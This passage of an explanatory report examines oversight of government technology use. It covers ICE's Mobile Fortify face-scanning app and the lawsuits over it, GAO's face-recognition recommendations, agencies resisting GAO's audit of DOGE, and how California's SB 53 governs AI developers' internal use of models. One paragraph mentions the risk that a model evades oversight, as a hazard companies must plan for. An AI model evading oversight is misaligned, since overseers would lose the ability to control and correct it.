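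The officer learns less from this version. She receives either a message not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. That limits casual snooping, but she may have no way to judge whether the answer is right. Her chief does not own the system, much like the managers GAO surveyed in 2021 whose staff used other organisations' face recognition.

### Allegations and defence

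The State of Illinois and Chicago allege that agents had used Mobile Fortify in the field more than 100,000 times by January 2026. They say two agents stopped Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago man who was walking home from the gym without identification. He told the agents he was a citizen. According to the complaint, the agents handcuffed him in their car, scanned his face and then acknowledged that he was a citizen. In another stop, agents questioned two teenagers on bicycles near a school. One said he was 16 and a citizen, and an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?"

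The complaint's main objection is that agents had no grounds to stop and scan Gutierrez in the first place, though DHS might cite his case in the app's favour because the scan confirmed his citizenship. The complaint also alleges that ICE abandoned an older procedure in which officers wrote down whom they planned to arrest and got a supervisor's approval before going out. When agents scan strangers, they learn the name only after the stop has begun.

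DHS rejects the accusations. According to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article based on Guardian reporting, DHS said the app does not violate constitutional rights or endanger privacy, uses a high threshold for matches and searches only limited immigration databases. DHS also said that using the app is lawful and that no court had restricted it.

With a high threshold, the software reports a match only when two faces are very similar. This reduces false matches but produces more searches that find nobody, and an agent might wrongly take an empty result as a sign that someone has no legal status. Both kinds of error are hard to estimate without test results from the street, where light is poor and people move. If one scan in 1,000 returned the wrong name, 100,000 scans would misidentify 100 people, and at one in 100 the figure would be 1,000. tportal cites a 404 Media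 report that the app gave two different wrong names for one detained woman, which shows that such errors happen but not how often.

### What the judges have decided

A complaint gives one side's account. By November 2026, judges in the main lawsuits about face scanning had not ruled on whether Mobile Fortify is lawful, though judges had ruled on related matters such as arrests and access to evidence.

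| Case | Subject | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Chicago v. DHS | Street scans, among other immigration tactics | No relief by 1 November 2026; ruling on dismissal scheduled for 17 November |
| EPIC and three citizens v. DHS | An alleged secret policy of recording people who observe agents | Filed in July 2026; the claims were untested when reported |
| M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley, Oregon | Arrests without a warrant | Preliminary injunction against the government, 27 February 2026 |
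| California case on arrest tactics | Data on agents' phones | Government in contempt, with a fine of $500 a day |

Illinois and Chicago argue that Congress allowed DHS to collect biometric data only in narrow circumstances, mainly at the border and in removal proceedings. They also call the policy arbitrary, partly because it departs so far from CBP's practice with travellers. Under US administrative law, an agency may usually change its policy but must give a reasoned explanation, so a court can reject an unexplained change as arbitrary even if the agency had the power to make it.

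In March 2026, the government asked the judge, Sara Ellis, to dismiss the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, she then gave the state and city access to evidence that the government had produced in a related lawsuit, heard argument on the dismissal in September, and in October quashed a subpoena that they had sent to an immigrants' rights group. They may try again, but if she dismisses the whole case, they will lose the power to demand evidence through it.

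In the other lawsuit, EPIC (2026) and three citizens allege that DHS adopted a secret policy of collecting records on people who observed or recorded its agents. The complaint quotes a memo that told agents to "capture all images, license plates, identifications". Biometric Update's *DHS accused of tracking immigration observers and retaliating through Global Entry* gives the example of Nicole Cleland of Minnesota, who says a Border Patrol agent called her by name, although she had not given it, and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later, DHS revoked her membership of a programme for faster border checks.

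The sequence is suspicious but does not prove that the scan led to the revocation. EPIC infers the policy from repeated incidents and internal instructions, and the complaint does not establish which systems hold the plaintiffs' records. CBP denies that it revokes memberships in retaliation for protected speech. In April 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told lawmakers the agency had no database of protesters, but acknowledged that agents may collect biometric information from people they believe are interfering. Both statements could be true if agents store the information in an ordinary case file.

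The Oregon ruling came closer to controlling how agents use software. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that officers had to testify about Elite, an app that maps people with some past contact with the immigration system. One witness said its leads were generally "not accurate". Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that officers had probably made unlawful arrests because they had not properly assessed whether people would flee before a warrant arrived. His order restricted the arrests rather than the app. Such an order still applies if the agency replaces the software, but it doesn't protect people whom agents scan and release.

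Courts can also make agencies follow their own rules, within limits. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that the attorney general had to follow his own regulations on deportation cases while they remained in force. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents had recorded conversations without the approval that their agency's manual required. The Court let prosecutors use the recordings, partly because it feared that agencies would write fewer protective rules if judges punished every breach. Directive 026-11 resembles the manual more than the regulations, so even if DHS had left it in place, a person scanned in breach of it might have struggled to enforce it.

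### Recommendations without orders

GAO cannot order an agency to do anything. After its 2021 survey found that most agencies did not know which outside face recognition systems their staff used, it made two recommendations to each of thirteen agencies, first to track the use of systems from outside the federal government and then to assess the risks. GAO has published the status of all 26 recommendations as of March 2026.

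| Status | Track outside systems | Assess their risks |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 11 | 6 |
| No longer valid because the agency had no current or planned use | 0 | 4 |
| Partly addressed | 2 | 0 |
| Open | 0 | 3 |

This is a good record for GAO, which can only make recommendations. In October 2021, for example, the Postal Inspection Service began requiring inspectors to record the system, date, employee and case number. Other agencies took much longer, including the State Department's security service, which didn't adopt a policy until August 2025. GAO was still checking whether that policy would capture face recognition systems and their risks.

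Some agencies stopped using outside systems. The IRS's criminal investigators introduced an approval and tracking procedure in December 2022 and told GAO in May 2024 that nobody had used such a system since. Having to ask for approval may have deterred staff, they may have had no need for the systems, or someone may have used one without recording it.

The two agencies that had not finished setting up tracking, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the Drug Enforcement Administration, both belong to the Department of Justice. In December 2023 the department issued an interim policy that required its agencies to track face recognition, but then put the final version on hold. The firearms bureau had not drafted its own policy, and the drug agency paused its draft. Both told GAO they were waiting for the department. Nearly five years after GAO's report, neither had assessed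 the risks of the outside systems its staff used.

The department's delay explains only part of this. The FBI and the US Marshals Service belong to the same department, and both had adopted tracking rules by October 2022, before the interim policy existed. GAO's account gives no reason why the firearms and drug agencies could not have done the same, but GAO could not penalise them for waiting.

GAO closed many of the tracking recommendations as "implemented" after an agency issued a directive, a user guide or a notice to staff. Those documents require employees to report their searches but don't show whether they do. CBP is among the agencies that implemented both recommendations, because it now requires staff to notify its privacy office about such technology and assessed two commercial systems. The recommendations do not cover Mobile Fortify, which is a federal system.

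### Agencies that would not answer

Auditors need access to records to make useful recommendations. In September 2026 GAO published the results of an 18-month audit of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose teams President Trump had placed inside federal agencies. The audit examined which government systems the teams could enter and how agencies protected the data. It did not cover AI, but an auditor would need much the same records to check how staff use it.

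Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports that GAO asked six agencies for information. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond. The Department of Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration gave incomplete answers. GAO established that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems at those four agencies, but could not determine how much the teams could see or change.

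Three of the agencies gave pending litigation or the nature of the information as their reason. The consumer bureau, which described its teams' access to eight systems and supplied some training records, complained of "an undue burden on its operations". NOAA's general counsel doubted that GAO had authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that it had a statutory right to the information and had routinely obtained such records from these and other agencies.

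The concerns about litigation and security had some basis, since a list of who can enter which system would help an attacker. But GAO must keep such records as confidential as the agency does, and it had previously reached accommodations with three of these agencies. Two agencies did not reply, and so raised neither concern.

Other reviews met similar resistance. In a separate report, GAO said that the White House had not responded to requests for DOGE staff's training records and financial disclosures. The Washington Post reported that a lawyer for the health department told GAO that the department's position had not changed and that it wanted to "close out the engagement". At the Treasury, where auditors did get enough access, GAO found that a DOGE employee had not always followed security rules for payment systems, and traced this to controls that the responsible bureau had not fully put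 in place.

Federal law lets GAO's head sue an agency for records, but a lawsuit can take longer than the audit. And when GAO's head sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for an energy task force's records, a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO was entitled to them.

Veterans Affairs did cooperate when its own inspector general, whose office is inside the department, reviewed its chatbots. An organisation can therefore cooperate with one auditor while ignoring another, depending partly on who the auditor is and what the audit covers.

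### AI developers' use of their own models

AI developers can use a new model internally for months before they release it, or never release it. Customers and independent testers have no product to examine during that time. The company's own safety policy may be the main rule on how its staff use the model, and the company can rewrite that policy.

The EU's AI Act does not cover some of this use. Its duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97 extends this to a company that builds its own model into a product it sells, but exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps researchers write code might be exempt, at least until the company releases it.

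California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, covers AI developers' internal use of their models. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

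The company writes the framework, so the law does not set a particular limit on internal use, but the company must follow what it has written. It may change the framework, and if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by these duties.

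A similar duty would have helped with Directive 026-11. DHS could still have withdrawn the directive, but it would have had to publish its reasons within a month. The privacy board's staff would not have had to ask whether the directive was in force, and courts and legislators could have examined the reasons.

Outsiders cannot tell from a published framework whether the company follows it. SB 53 requires a company to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them, but a company that monitors its own use poorly will discover fewer. The summaries on internal use are exempt from public-records requests, so journalists cannot compare them with the published framework. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report certain dangers, and these employees may be best placed to notice when a company departs from its policy.

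### Who can demand records and who can punish

Outside checks differ in whether they can force an organisation to produce records and whether they can make it pay for breaking a rule.

| Check | Can it demand records? | Can it impose a penalty? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Yes, once a lawsuit gets far enough | Yes, including injunctions and fines | Somebody with a legal claim has to sue |
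| Legislature | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, by changing the law or cutting funds | The majority usually has to agree |
| GAO | Yes, by statute, but it may have to sue | No | Agencies can delay or ignore it |
| Inspector general | Yes, within the department | No, but it can refer crimes to prosecutors | The department decides whether to follow its advice |
| Paid auditor | Only as far as a contract or law allows | Rarely, though it can refuse to certify | The organisation under audit usually pays |
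| Whistleblower | No, but may already have seen them | No | Risks retaliation |
| Press | Only through public-records laws | No | Depends on leaks, requests and public interest |

Courts have the strongest powers, but they act slowly and may impose small penalties. In the California case, Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data* reports that the judge fined the government $500 a day for not complying with an order to copy the contents of phones that agents had used in their operations. A year of fines would total $182,500, which a large department could easily afford, though a contempt finding also embarrasses its lawyers and may lead to harsher orders.

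A legislature can write a rule that the agency cannot withdraw. In January 2026, Democratic members of Congress introduced a bill to ban Mobile Fortify and similar apps except at ports of entry. They were in the minority, as were the members who asked for the DOGE audit. The minority can write letters, ask GAO for help and introduce bills, but it generally cannot issue a subpoena or pass a law on its own. If the same party controls the agency and the legislature, the members with the most power to investigate may be the least willing to do so.

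Under New York City's hiring law, an employer chooses and pays the auditor who tests its software. The auditor can insist on good evidence, but if it is too strict, the employer may choose another one next year. A law can reduce this problem by giving a regulator the right to select the auditor or read the auditor's working papers. A company that voluntarily invites evaluators can usually decide what they see and when they leave.

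Whistleblowers and reporters cannot compel anyone, but they are often the ones who uncover the use. 404 Media revealed Mobile Fortify's existence from leaked emails. At the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, an IT employee told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE staff had unlawfully accessed its case systems. A news outlet published the allegations the next day. According to GAO, the board's inspector general then investigated, and GAO reviewed DOGE's access at Congress's request. Neither office is known to have been investigating before the employee spoke.

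These checks therefore depend on one another. A reporter with a leaked email needs a court or legislature to force a change, and a judge needs somebody to bring a case. An agency can weaken all of them by weakening one. Biometric Update calls the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board "virtually incapacitated" because it has lost most of its members. The board's staff could still discover that Directive 026-11 was missing, but they could only recommend that DHS put it back.
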